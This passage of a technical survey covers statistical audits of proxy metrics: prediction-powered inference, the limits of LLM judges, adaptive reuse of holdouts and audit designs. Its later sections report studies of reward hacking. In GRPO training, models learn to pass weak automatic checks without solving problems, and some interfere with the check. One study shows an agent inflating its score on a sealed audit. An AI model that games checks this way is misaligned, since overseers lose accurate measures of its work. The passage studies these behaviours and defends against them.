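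In a plain audit, the editors grade a random sample of n visits, and the site averages the grades. The standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single grade, here 0.44. With 400 grades, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.3 points, either side of the average. If the editors rejected 104 of the 400 articles, the site would put the true rate between 21.7% and 30.3%. Halving the interval would take 1,600 grades.

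This formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If the editors rejected none of the 400 articles, the formula would give an interval of zero width, although a true rejection rate as high as 0.7% would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

### Correcting the proxy with the audit

The site has a dwell time for every visit, not just the audited ones. Suppose it uses dwell time and its other logs to predict the probability that the editors would reject each article. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, give a way to combine such predictions with a small set of trusted labels:

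estimate = average prediction over all visits + average of (grade − prediction) over audited visits

For example, the predictions might average 0.15 over a million visits. On the 400 audited visits they average 0.14, but the editors rejected 25% of the articles, so the predictions were 0.11 too low on average. Adding 0.11 to 0.15 gives a corrected estimate of 0.26.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, even if they are random numbers. Because the audited visits are a random sample, the predictions have the same expected average there as elsewhere, so the two averages cancel on average, leaving the expected grade. This holds only if the site did not fit the prediction model to the same 400 grades, or if it used a method such as cross-fitting, which predicts each grade with a model fitted to other grades.

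Bad predictions do make the estimate less precise. If they vary as much as the grades but have nothing to do with them, the variance doubles. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by giving the predictions a weight λ:

estimate = average grade + λ × (average prediction over all visits − average prediction over audited visits)

This is the correction that MLA-UCB applies to each action. A λ of 0 gives the plain audit, and a λ of 1 gives the original method. If the site has so many unaudited visits that their average prediction is almost exact, the variance of the estimate is

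(1/n) × [σ² − 2λC + λ²s²]

where C is the covariance between grades and predictions, and s² is the variance of the predictions. The best weight is λ = C/s². Substituting it in, and writing ρ for the correlation C/(σs), gives

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²)

This is why n labels can do the work of n/(1 − ρ²). The table applies the formula to the 400 grades.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of labels | 95% interval, in points |
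|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | ±4.3 |
| 0.2 | 417 | ±4.2 |
| 0.6 | 625 | ±3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 | ±1.9 |

Weak proxies add very little information to an audited sample. One company in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop put the correlation between predicted and real survey answers at about 0.2. At that correlation, combining the predictions with an audit of 400 labels would help about as much as adding 17 labels.

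The site has to estimate the weight λ from the audited sample. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that, when samples are large, the method with this estimated weight is still never worse than a plain audit. In small samples, the error in λ adds some variance. If grades and predictions are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the correction helps on average only when ρ² is above 1/(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The correlation must therefore exceed about 0.05 with 400 labels and 0.24 with 20.

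Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on scientific datasets for which they already had the true values. They counted how many labels a researcher would need to reject a false hypothesis, such as that at most 20% of galaxies are spiral.

| Question | Labels needed alone | Labels needed with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Link between protein structure and chemical modification | 799 | 316 |
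| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 449 | 189 |
| Median activity of a yeast gene | 900 | 764 |
| Whether the Amazon lost forest | 35 | 21 |

Confidence intervals computed by treating the predictions as true measurements missed the correct value on every dataset. The savings in labelled data are probably larger than a website could expect from dwell time, because researchers had built most of these models to predict the quantity being measured or something close to it.

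### Planning an audit

A designer can estimate the savings before paying for any labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when predictions are plentiful, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly ρ². It also shows how to get ρ² from figures that developers usually publish about a classifier.

Suppose the site wants an 80% chance of detecting that its rejection rate is 26% rather than 20%. A plain audit would need about 420 labels. The site also has a classifier that flags 80% of the articles the editors would reject and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It therefore flags 35.6% of all articles, and the squared correlation between its flags and the editors' decisions is ρ² = 0.30. Using the classifier would reduce the number of labels needed to about 290, a reduction of less than a third, even though the classifier is right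 about 80% of articles.

The site can combine several proxies, but the benefit depends on how much they overlap. Suppose dwell time has a correlation of 0.4 with the editors' grades and a language model's verdict has a correlation of 0.6. If the two proxies are uncorrelated with each other, together they explain 52% of the variance in the grades, and 400 labels are as informative as 833 would be without proxies. If their correlation with each other is 0.5, the 400 labels are equivalent to 638, barely more than the 625 from the language model alone.

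Running a good language model on every visit may be expensive. One solution is a cascade, in which the site logs dwell time for all visits, has the model judge 10,000 of them and has editors grade 400. The site then uses the model's verdicts to correct the dwell times, after correcting the model against the editors' grades. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiPPI, a method that calculates which combinations of proxies to collect, and how many of each, for a given budget. If the designer knows how the proxies and the truth vary together, no other method has a lower worst-case error. In practice the designer has to estimate this from a pilot sample, which makes the result somewhat less precise. In tests on language model evaluation, the method relied on cheap judges when the budget was small and added expensive ones as the budget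 grew.

Audits are often used to decide which of two systems is better. If both systems respond to the same inputs, the audit estimates the average difference between their grades, so the correlation that matters is between the differences in proxy scores and the differences in expert grades. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) rates automatic translation metrics by squaring this correlation for each pair of systems and averaging the results. A metric with a score of 0.4 saves about 40% of the human judgements. Squaring removes the sign, so even a metric that tends to score the worse translation higher can save labels, with the correction giving it a negative weight.

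### What a judge can save when it is no better than the system

Many developers use one language model to judge another, usually because the judge's ratings match people's. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's judgments matched those of human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

A judge can agree with experts often and still be useless. Suppose experts approve 95% of a chatbot's replies, and a judge approves a random 95% without reading them. The judge agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time and its average verdict is right, but its verdicts have zero correlation with theirs, so using it does not reduce the number of expert labels needed. A judge with high agreement can also be biased. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that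 a judge with 85% agreement can overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without a correction, such a judge is certain to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

A judge can even rank systems in exactly the reverse order. Suppose it grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so more accurate systems get lower scores.

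An audit can correct these biases, but Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can save only a limited share of the expert labels when it makes errors at least as often as the system does. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The most useful judge with that accuracy flags every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are flagging correct ones. It therefore flags 20% of the answers, and half of those are wrong. The unflagged answers are all correct, so only the flagged ones are uncertain, with a variance of 0.25. Averaged over all answers, the variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge. This 44% reduction makes 400 expert labels as informative as 720 would be without the judge.

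The same argument works at any accuracy. The multiplier approaches 2 as the chatbot's accuracy approaches 100%, but never exceeds 2, however many verdicts the judge gives. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the chatbot, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could make each label worth up to eight.

In experiments with 2024 models, the multiplier was almost always below two, and often well below. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting a judge report its confidence raised the multiplier a little, but not above two when the judge evaluated a stronger model.

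The theorem covers any proxy verdict, including users' votes. If experts approve 90% of a chatbot's replies and users' votes match the experts' verdicts less than 90% of the time, the votes can at most halve the number of expert labels needed for an equally precise estimate of the approval rate. This limit gets harder to avoid as systems improve.

### Auditing many policies at once

These intervals apply only to a single policy that the site fixed before it drew the audited sample. That condition fails if the site uses the audit to choose among policies. Suppose it tests 1,000 policies on the same 400 labels, and all of them have a true rejection rate of 26%. If their sampling errors were independent, the best-scoring policy would appear 3.24 standard errors better than it is, with a rejection rate of about 19%. Real policies often make the same choices, so their errors are correlated and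 the gap is smaller. The prediction-powered correction shrinks each policy's error, but the site can still select a policy because its error happens to be favourable.

A simple bound shows how many labels would prevent this. For grades between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that one policy's audited average is off by more than ε to 2exp(−2nε²). With N policies, the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ gives

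n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

The table uses an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence.

| Policies covered | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 740 |
| 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500 |
| All settings of ten 32-bit numbers | 45,000 |

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so covering a thousand policies takes less than three times as many labels as covering one. But the bound is useless for modern neural networks, which have millions or billions of parameters.

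The bound is also conservative. For a single policy with a rejection rate near 26%, the usual confidence interval reaches ±5 points with about 300 labels. Because Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the grades and ignores their variance, a good proxy doesn't reduce the number of labels the bound requires. With λ = 1, the bound requires four times as many labels, since the difference between grade and prediction can be anywhere from −1 to 1. A designer who wants to cover many policies and benefit from a proxy needs a bound based on variance.

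If only the final policy matters, it is cheaper to choose it with one set of labels and audit it with a new set. Publishing a ranking is harder, because every position has to be right at once. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. On the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site where people compare language models, the data in October 2026 were compatible with the top model ranking anywhere from 1st to 29th.

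### Using the same labels again

Designers rarely list their candidate policies in advance. They test one, look at the score, change something and test again. They learn a little from each score about the particular cases in the sample, so later policies can come to fit those cases.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an extreme case. They gave each of 20,000 data points 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They split the points into a training half and a held-out half, then built a classifier from 500 features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves. Its accuracy on the held-out half appeared to be over 63%.

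Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares each candidate's average score on the two halves. If the scores are close, it only confirms that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It can answer a very large number of questions, provided that few of them expose overfitting. In the simulation, it prevented the false result. But for an error of 0.05 and just 100 questions, the constants in the proof require over five million labels, so the guarantee does not apply to a small expert sample.

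Limiting the detail in each audit's answer is more practical. If the audit returns only "pass" or "fail" and the designer's next step depends only on the answers so far, at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different policies could come up in ten audits. By the simple bound, about 2,100 labels are enough for all of them. If the audit returned the exact average instead, there would be far more possible sequences of answers, and the same argument would require about 18,000 labels.

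The danger is greater when a program does the tuning. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, study an agent rewarded for reducing its error on a sealed audit, a set of cases it can't train on or inspect. If the agent also loses reward when the error rises, the intermediate changes cancel and the total reward depends only on the first and last scores. The total can then exceed the true improvement by at most twice the largest sampling error among the models the agent could reach, however long it trains.

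That largest error can be very large for a flexible model. When Mittal and Gupta let a model train directly on a reused audit of 24 cases, its apparent improvement was 2.39 while its true performance fell by 1.50. Another attack used only the scores the audit returned. It produced a false gain of 3.24, above the theorem's threshold of 1.64, and succeeded in all 20 runs. Each of three changes kept the false gain below the threshold: rounding the scores, scoring a fresh subsample each time, or releasing a score only once.

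Zhang and colleagues' Algorithm 2 avoids the problem by using a new slice of expert labels in each epoch.

### Labels from an older policy

An audit of last year's chatbot does not measure this year's, because the new one writes different replies. The correction for the proxy may not carry over either. In the earlier best-of-1,000 example, the reward model's errors average zero over ordinary replies, and 400 labels on such replies would confirm this to within about 0.1. But the winning reply has, on average, a proxy score of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. A designer who applied the old correction of zero would therefore estimate its value at 4.6, with a narrow interval that excludes the true value. To correct the estimate, the designer needs labels on winning replies.

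Optimisation can also make the proxy useless for the new audit. In the original version of the two-article page, with numerical costs, the correlation between the editors' costs and the dwell costs is 0.60 if the site chooses articles at random. If the site minimises dwell cost, every visit has a dwell cost of 0.2. Because the proxy no longer varies, it can't explain any of the variation in the editors' costs, so it doesn't make an estimate from 400 labels any more precise.

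Sometimes a designer can reuse old labels by reweighting them. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to take some action, each label on that action counts three times. Suppose the old policy showed the quiz on 5% of late-evening visits and the report on 95% of all others, while the new one always shows the quiz late in the evening and the report at other times. An audit of 400 visits under the old policy would contain about four late-evening quizzes, each with a weight of 20. By a standard approximation, which divides the sample size by 1 + χ², the 400 labels are worth about 83. For a chatbot the problem is much worse, because the weight for a reply multiplies the ratios for all its words. (The page has an easier solution if the editors graded both articles on each audited visit, since those grades apply to any policy.)

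A simulator can partly make up for limited real data. One method in *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) runs the new policy in a simulator and corrects the average result with reweighted outcomes from the old policy. Its confidence intervals contained the true value at about the intended rate in tests on inventory management, robotics and medical treatment. But the correction depends on the weights, and Mandyam and colleagues note that standard methods struggle when the two policies are very different.

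### When the experts disagree or are wrong

Random disagreement between experts averages out, but it limits how far a proxy can reduce the number of expert labels needed. If this disagreement accounts for half of the variance in the grades, even a proxy that perfectly predicted the experts' average opinion would have a ρ² of 0.5, so using it could only double the effective number of labels.

If experts can make only 400 judgements, it is better to grade 400 cases once than 200 cases twice, because a second grade on the same case adds less information about the average than a grade on a new case. It is still worth grading a few cases twice to measure how much the experts disagree.

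Differences in strictness are more serious because they don't average out over cases. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on business decisions, acknowledges that another batch of expert evaluators would have produced different numbers. If editors' average rejection rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and four editors share the 400 cases, the choice of editors adds a standard error of 5/√4 = 2.5 points, more than the 2.2 from the choice of cases. The interval widens from ±4.3 to about ±6.5 points, and more grades from the same four editors would not bring it below ±4.9.

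Errors that all the experts share are worse still, because they never average out. Suppose that 26% of articles are truly bad, but editors miss a fifth of those and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. Their rejection rate is then 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.05 = 24.5%. If the site knew both error rates, it could undo this:

true rate = (0.245 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.05) = 0.26

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the evaluation of language models by other models. For experts, the rates must come from a more careful review of some cases, and the estimate is sensitive to them. If the site knew only that editors miss between 10% and 30% of bad articles and wrongly reject up to 10% of good ones, the true rate of bad articles could be anywhere from 18% to 35%, even with unlimited grades.

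These errors distort comparisons between systems less, if the error rates are the same for both. With the error rates above, true failure rates of 26% and 20% appear as 24.5% and 20%, so the gap shrinks but the first system still looks worse. But a chatbot trained to please may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If experts missed half of the first system's failures and still only a fifth of the second's, the first would appear to fail 16.7% of the time and look better than the second.

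A reward model that shares the experts' mistake can hide it, because its scores will correlate strongly with theirs and the prediction-powered interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value. The same thing happens if some of the "expert" labels come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement with ground truth on 54 coding cases, but discloses that human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39, so for most of the cases the agreement is between two models.

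## Which cases should be sent to the expert?

A random audit gives every case the same chance of reaching an expert, even when the expert's grade would make little difference. A site that can request grades as it runs could instead send the expert the most informative cases. It also has to decide how many grades to request.

### The price of seeing the truth

In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) study a learner whose regret increases by a fixed amount, c, each time it observes the reward of its action. On other rounds it learns nothing. They prove that, in the worst case, any such learner's regret over T rounds is at least of order c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). When observations add nothing to regret, a learner that observes every reward can keep its regret to about √T.

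The bound reflects a trade-off between the cost of observations and the loss from mistakes. Suppose the true rewards of two articles differ by Δ. Telling them apart takes around 1/Δ² observations, at a total cost of c/Δ². Picking one without observing anything risks losing Δ on each of T rounds, or TΔ in total. If Δ is large, a few observations are enough, and if it is tiny, a mistake loses little. The hardest case is in between, where c/Δ² equals TΔ, which gives Δ = (c/T)^(1/3). With a million rounds and c = 1, the largest possible loss on a single round, this Δ is 0.01. Either choice then leads to a loss of about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 1,000 when observations are free.

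Their simplest algorithm runs a standard bandit method, pays for the first n rewards and then stops paying. Suppose the method's regret over n observed rounds is at most M√n, where M is a constant. Its average regret per round is then M/√n, and the proof assumes that this average gets no worse after the payments stop. The total cost is therefore at most

cn + TM/√n

which is lowest when n = (TM/2c)^(2/3). With a million rounds, M = 2 and c = 1, the learner should buy 10,000 observations, and the limit on its total cost is 30,000. If the price rises to 8, it should buy only 2,500, and the limit doubles to 60,000.

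The best n also grows with T, but more slowly. With a thousand times as many rounds, the learner should request a hundred times as many observations. A fixed set of expert labels is therefore the right size for only one length of run. A site that keeps running should keep requesting labels, but for a shrinking share of its visits.

Without context, a learner that skips one observation has no new information on the next round, so it has no reason to start buying again and only has to decide when to stop. With context, it can also choose which visits to buy observations for. Tucker and colleagues propose a heuristic that buys an observation if doing so would lower an upper bound on total future regret by more than c. On 1,000 rounds of data from Yahoo's front page, the heuristic did as well as a linear model fitted in advance to all the data for free. The simple algorithm did poorly because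 it bought more observations than it needed.

This learner has no proxy to use between observations, but a proxy might not improve the worst case. When each label has a price, Lee and Kosorok's guarantee for a learner that always sees a proxy also leads to a T^(2/3) bound.

### Auditing where the proxy is unsure

Selective labelling can also reduce the number of expert labels needed to evaluate a single policy. The prediction-powered estimate stays unbiased when some cases are more likely than others to enter the audit, as long as the site divides each correction by that case's probability of inclusion. Zrnic and Candès showed in 2024 that the best probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the proxy's error in each kind of case, according to Sfyraki and Wang's *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026). A case with error e and probability π adds about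 e²/π to the variance and uses π labels on average, so for a fixed labelling budget the total variance is lowest when π is proportional to e.

Suppose the proxy's typical error on the two-article page is 0.1 on ordinary visits and 0.5 late in the evening. A random audit of 400 visits would include about 80 late-evening ones. The best audit of the same size would include 222 and be as precise as a random audit of 716 visits.

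The rule can do worse than random sampling if the site misjudges where the proxy fails. Suppose the site believes that the typical error on ordinary visits is 0.02 when it is really 0.2. It would then use only 55 of its 400 labels on ordinary visits and give each of those 55 a large weight. The estimate would still be unbiased, but no more precise than a random audit of about 166 visits.

Zrnic and Candès guard against this by averaging their rule's probabilities with those of uniform random sampling, with equal weight on each. Sfyraki and Wang reran their code on the same post-election survey, changing only this weight. Uniform sampling alone produced slightly narrower intervals than the equal mixture. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, it was comparable to the mixture and often better.

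Sfyraki and Wang suggest that poor estimates of the proxy's uncertainty may be part of the reason, but they doubt that this explains everything. They also prove that one method of learning the audit probability over time settles on the highest value the budget allows. This result covers only rules that ignore the current case, so it does not show that a well-informed choice of cases would fail.

### Auditing where the new policy differs from the old

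A site may want to use records from an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, derive which records an expert should label for this purpose. In the simplest version, the probability of labelling a record is proportional to how uncertain the true outcome is given the proxy, multiplied by how much more often the new policy would lead to the record's situation and action than the old one did.

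In the earlier example, the new policy always shows the quiz in the late evening and the report at other times. The old policy showed the quiz on only 5% of late-evening visits, so 400 random labels were worth about 83 for evaluating the new policy. If the site can choose which records the editors grade, it should pick about 80 late-evening quizzes and 320 reports from other times. It can skip actions the new policy would never take. The 400 labels are then worth the full 400, provided that the editors' grades are equally unpredictable in both groups and the log is large. The site would need about 8,000 logged visits to find 80 late-evening quizzes.

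Chae and colleagues tested their method with a nonprofit that helps homeless people. The nonprofit's outreach workers write a casenote after every contact with a client. There are about 40,000 notes, and the analysis followed 775 clients over two years. The researchers wanted to know what would happen if workers contacted each client more often, raising the client's outreach intensity by one fifth of its range.

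Social work students coded notes for progress towards housing. A language model could code all the notes cheaply, but it was biased. In a sample from 2019, human coders found a major milestone in 4.6% of notes, while the model found one in about 1%. Using the expert labels, the researchers estimated that more frequent contact would raise the share of clients whose housing improved, from 22.5% to 27.9%.

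| Outcome | Budget, as a share of full annotation | Expert labels saved, compared with random annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in housing placement | 30–50% | 26–31% |
| Progress towards a housing application | 30–60% | 25–28% |
| Votes on chatbot replies, from Arena | 30–50% | 37–48% |

A rule that used only the uncertainty about outcomes achieved little of this gain on the casenotes, which fits Sfyraki and Wang's results. A plausible reason is that a designer can usually work out how two policies differ more reliably than where a proxy is wrong.

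The savings may not carry over to very small audits, because the budgets tested covered at least 30% of the cases. The researchers also measured precision by repeatedly drawing 600 of the same 775 clients, which makes the casenote results look more certain than they are.

### Auditing a model while it trains

During training, labels affect the system's behaviour as well as the designer's estimate of it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of labels in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

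The reward comes from a weak check, which is the proxy here. It is an automatic test that is easy to run, but the model can learn to pass it without solving the problem. The strong check, which takes the place of the expert, is more thorough but may be impractical to run on every response. A response that passes the weak check but fails the strong one is a "hack". The developer has to choose which of the responses that pass the weak check to audit with the strong one, and what reward to give any hacks found.

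An obvious choice is to give a caught hack the same reward as any other failure. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains four hacks, which pass the weak check and receive a reward of 3.5 each, and twelve failures, which receive 0.5 each. The group's average reward is 1.25.

| Treatment of the four hacks | Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
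| No audit | 3.5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Caught, treated as failures | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught, given the reflected penalty | −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

If caught hacks count as ordinary failures, every response in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group, but it still learns from hacks in unaudited groups. Li and colleagues therefore use a "reflected" penalty, 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing. This puts a caught hack as far below an ordinary failure as an uncaught one is above it, which exactly reverses the group's advantages.

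Even this penalty is too weak if the developer audits a random third of such groups. A hack's average advantage is then ⅔ × 2.25 − ⅓ × 2.25 = +0.75, so training still encourages hacking.

### Which passes to audit

The developer can get more from each label by auditing the groups in which hacks gain most. GRPO usually divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which makes a rare pass count for more. In a group of K responses, k of which pass while the others receive the ordinary failure reward, each pass has an advantage of

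√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)]

When a hack is the only one of 16 responses to pass, its advantage is 3.75. When twelve pass, each has an advantage of only 0.56. Auditing every pass takes one label in the first group and twelve in the second, where each label can reverse an advantage only about a seventh as large.

Li and colleagues' rule audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest weak passes, until the budget runs out. The budget is a fixed share of all weak passes, so the number of audits falls as hacks disappear. They prove that this order leaves hacks with the smallest total advantage among rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by their number of weak passes and use the same fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a label is no more useful in groups with many passes than in groups with few. This assumption could fail if hacks were concentrated in groups where nearly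 everything passes.

The researchers tested the rule in two environments where models had already learned to hack. In LeetCode, a 4-billion-parameter model solves programming problems. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model writes arithmetic expressions that must reach a target number. About a quarter of responses were hacks at the start, and training continued for 40 steps. The researchers chose the main measure and decision rule for each comparison before running it. The table gives the LeetCode results. Ranges cover three runs and single figures come from one run, except for the label count, which is approximate.

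| Weak passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none caught | 53% | 0 |
| A third, chosen individually at random | −2.5 | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| A third, in whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| A third, in whole groups with the fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes at each step | 0.5 | 46% | 3,348 |
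| The eight groups with the fewest passes at each step | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked only with the reflected penalty, and random audits failed even with it. In the one Countdown-Code run that audited groups at random, 50% of responses were hacks at the end, compared with 0.08% when the groups with the fewest passes were audited first.

The budget also has to be large enough. In LeetCode, auditing 20% of weak passes under the fewest-first rule eliminated nearly all hacks in both runs, but auditing 10% left hacks at 40% and 45% of responses. Before training, the developer can estimate whether a design will work by adding up the hacks' advantages on a sample of problems. A negative total means the audits should outweigh the gains from uncaught hacks. The sign of this total correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 that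 the researchers had predicted in advance.

The size of the total was a poor predictor of which design was best. A more elaborate rule made the total more negative but did worse in training than the fewest-first rule. In that trial, which started from a later checkpoint and audited 20% of passes, 31% of responses were still hacks at the end even under the fewest-first rule. The fewest-first rule may therefore work less well once hacking has had longer to spread.

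The strong check also missed some exploit attempts because it tested only whether the solution was correct. A response that interfered with the weak check kept its full reward if its solution was correct. With random group audits, 84–95% of responses in the last ten steps of LeetCode training attempted the exploit, about twice as many as the strong check classed as hacks. Under the fewest-first rule, less than 0.4% of responses attempted the exploit.

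### What unbiased corrections cost

The fewest-first rule does not reweight its labels by their probability of inclusion, so its updates differ on average from those of a full audit. Li and colleagues compared it with two corrections designed to match a full audit on average. The first audits individual passes at random and divides the change in a caught hack's reward by the audit probability. In Countdown-Code, where the budget was 28% of weak passes, this lowers a caught hack's reward from 1.2 to −5.94. Without the division, it would fall to −0.8. The second audits whole groups at random and divides the resulting change in advantages by the audit probability, which multiplies the change by about 3.6. Li and colleagues take this correction from a 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman.

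| Design in Countdown-Code | Hacks in the last ten steps | Accuracy on new problems, compared with fewest-first | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | below 1% | baseline | 1,393–1,403 |
| Unbiased correction of individual rewards | below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,225–1,355 |
| Unbiased correction of group advantages | 0.4–2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | 1,429 |
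| The same group correction, with more audits of groups with few passes | 0.3% | 1.2 points lower | 1,498 |
| Audit of every weak pass | 0.1% | 2.2 points lower to 2.1 higher | 5,089 |

Both unbiased corrections suppressed hacking, but the models solved fewer problems than with the fewest-first rule. In the run with the widest gap, accuracy was about 41% with the individual correction and 52% with the fewest-first rule. The full audit has the same average update as the group correction, yet it did about as well as the fewest-first rule. The loss must therefore come from the randomness of the corrections and the way they distribute audits, although the researchers have not identified which part of the randomness causes it.

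In a single run, changing the distribution of audits recovered most of the loss. To find good audit probabilities for that run, the researchers applied the strong check to 5,250 other passes, which are not included in the table. Some models' answers also exceeded the length limit, but letting them continue hardly changed the gap.

The results in LeetCode were less clear. The group correction eliminated nearly all hacks in two of three runs, and accuracy was similar to that under the fewest-first rule. But accuracy in LeetCode barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so it is weak evidence about the correction.

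The correction for individual rewards has another weakness if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because one extreme penalty then dominates its group. For example, if a Countdown-Code group contains four hacks and four failures and the audit catches one hack, the other three hacks receive advantages of +0.59 and the failures only +0.17. In the experiments that compared the designs, the researchers turned this division off for the individual correction. With it on, 19% of responses were still hacks at the end.

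Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman had a different aim. According to Li and colleagues, they estimated the results of a full test suite on a fixed set of coding attempts, without training a model, and targeted groups with more passes to reduce the estimate's variance. But the two aims do not always require opposite choices. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance of the group correction on their own data, these were also highest for groups with few passes.

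Labels that are good for training can still be misleading for evaluation. In the first five steps of LeetCode training, 55–63% of the passes audited under the fewest-first rule were hacks, compared with 44–46% under random group audits. Reporting the fewest-first figure as the overall rate would overstate how common hacking was, so measuring progress still requires a random audit or appropriate reweighting.

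Li and colleagues assume that the strong check is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy. If an expert always missed one kind of hack, audits would remove the incentive for every other kind but leave that one with its full reward, so training would favour it. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the same strong check supplied the labels and measured the results.

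Training would also have to wait for human experts, because the fewest-first rule used about 35 strong checks per training step and a step took about three minutes. The rule also needs a proxy verdict on every response in a group. A user who sees only one reply could not provide these verdicts, but a model trained to predict thumbs-up votes could.

### Using labels to repair the proxy

In Li and colleagues' method, the weak check has the same flaws after training as before, so the next model may need a new round of audits. Another option is to spend the labels on correcting the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write the true reward as the proxy reward plus an unknown correction, g, and learn g from an expert's preferences. Their method, preference-based reward repair, repeats four steps:

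1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Collect examples of its behaviour and of a reference policy's behaviour.
3. Ask the expert which example in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the preferences so far and add it to the original proxy.

In the traffic simulator described earlier, for example, an expert comparing a run with blocked on-ramps to one with ordinary driving would prefer the ordinary one, so the method learns to lower the reward for blocking ramps. As in an audit of winning replies, the expert judges behaviour that optimisation has produced.

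A single preference does not determine g, because the method could either raise the reward of the better example or lower that of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering it, since proxies usually cause trouble by overrating something. They minimise

preference loss + λ₁ × (average of g² over both examples, where the proxy ranked the pair correctly) + λ₂ × (average of g² over the preferred example, where it did not)

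The preference loss is high when the repaired reward ranks examples differently from the expert. The λ₁ term discourages changes to the reward where the proxy was already right, and the λ₂ term discourages changes to the better example's reward in pairs that the proxy misranked. Both terms fade over time, so the method can still correct a proxy that underrates good behaviour.

The researchers tested this in four simulated environments (traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world), running each test three times. For the numbers of preferences they tried, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from preferences alone. Its policies were also better than the reference policy in all four environments. Without the λ terms, the results were less stable and worse on average.

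In the experiments, a program generated the preferences from the known true reward, with some random error, so the results do not show how well the method handles mistakes that human experts share. The researchers prove that regret can grow as slowly as √T, but only for a version of the method that explores more widely, and only when returns are a weighted sum of known features. They left the extra exploration out of the experiments because it was impractical in complex environments.

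Developers can use a repaired proxy to train new policies without further labels, and the researchers found that this worked reliably across random seeds. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, training for longer on the repaired reward gave the same or better results. In the insulin simulation, longer training eventually reduced true performance, so a repaired proxy may need new labels if a developer optimises it harder than during the repair.

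## Can a better proxy be built from past records of the true outcome?

Suppose a news site wants to know whether a new page design will lead more readers to renew their subscriptions next year. It has shown the design to a random half of its readers for two weeks, so it has data on reading habits but not on renewals. Last year's records cover both, but nobody had seen the new design then. Statisticians call an early or cheap measurement, such as reading habits here, a surrogate when they use it to predict a later or more expensive outcome. If the true outcome were the editors' judgement rather than renewals, the older records would be visits the editors had already graded.

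### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

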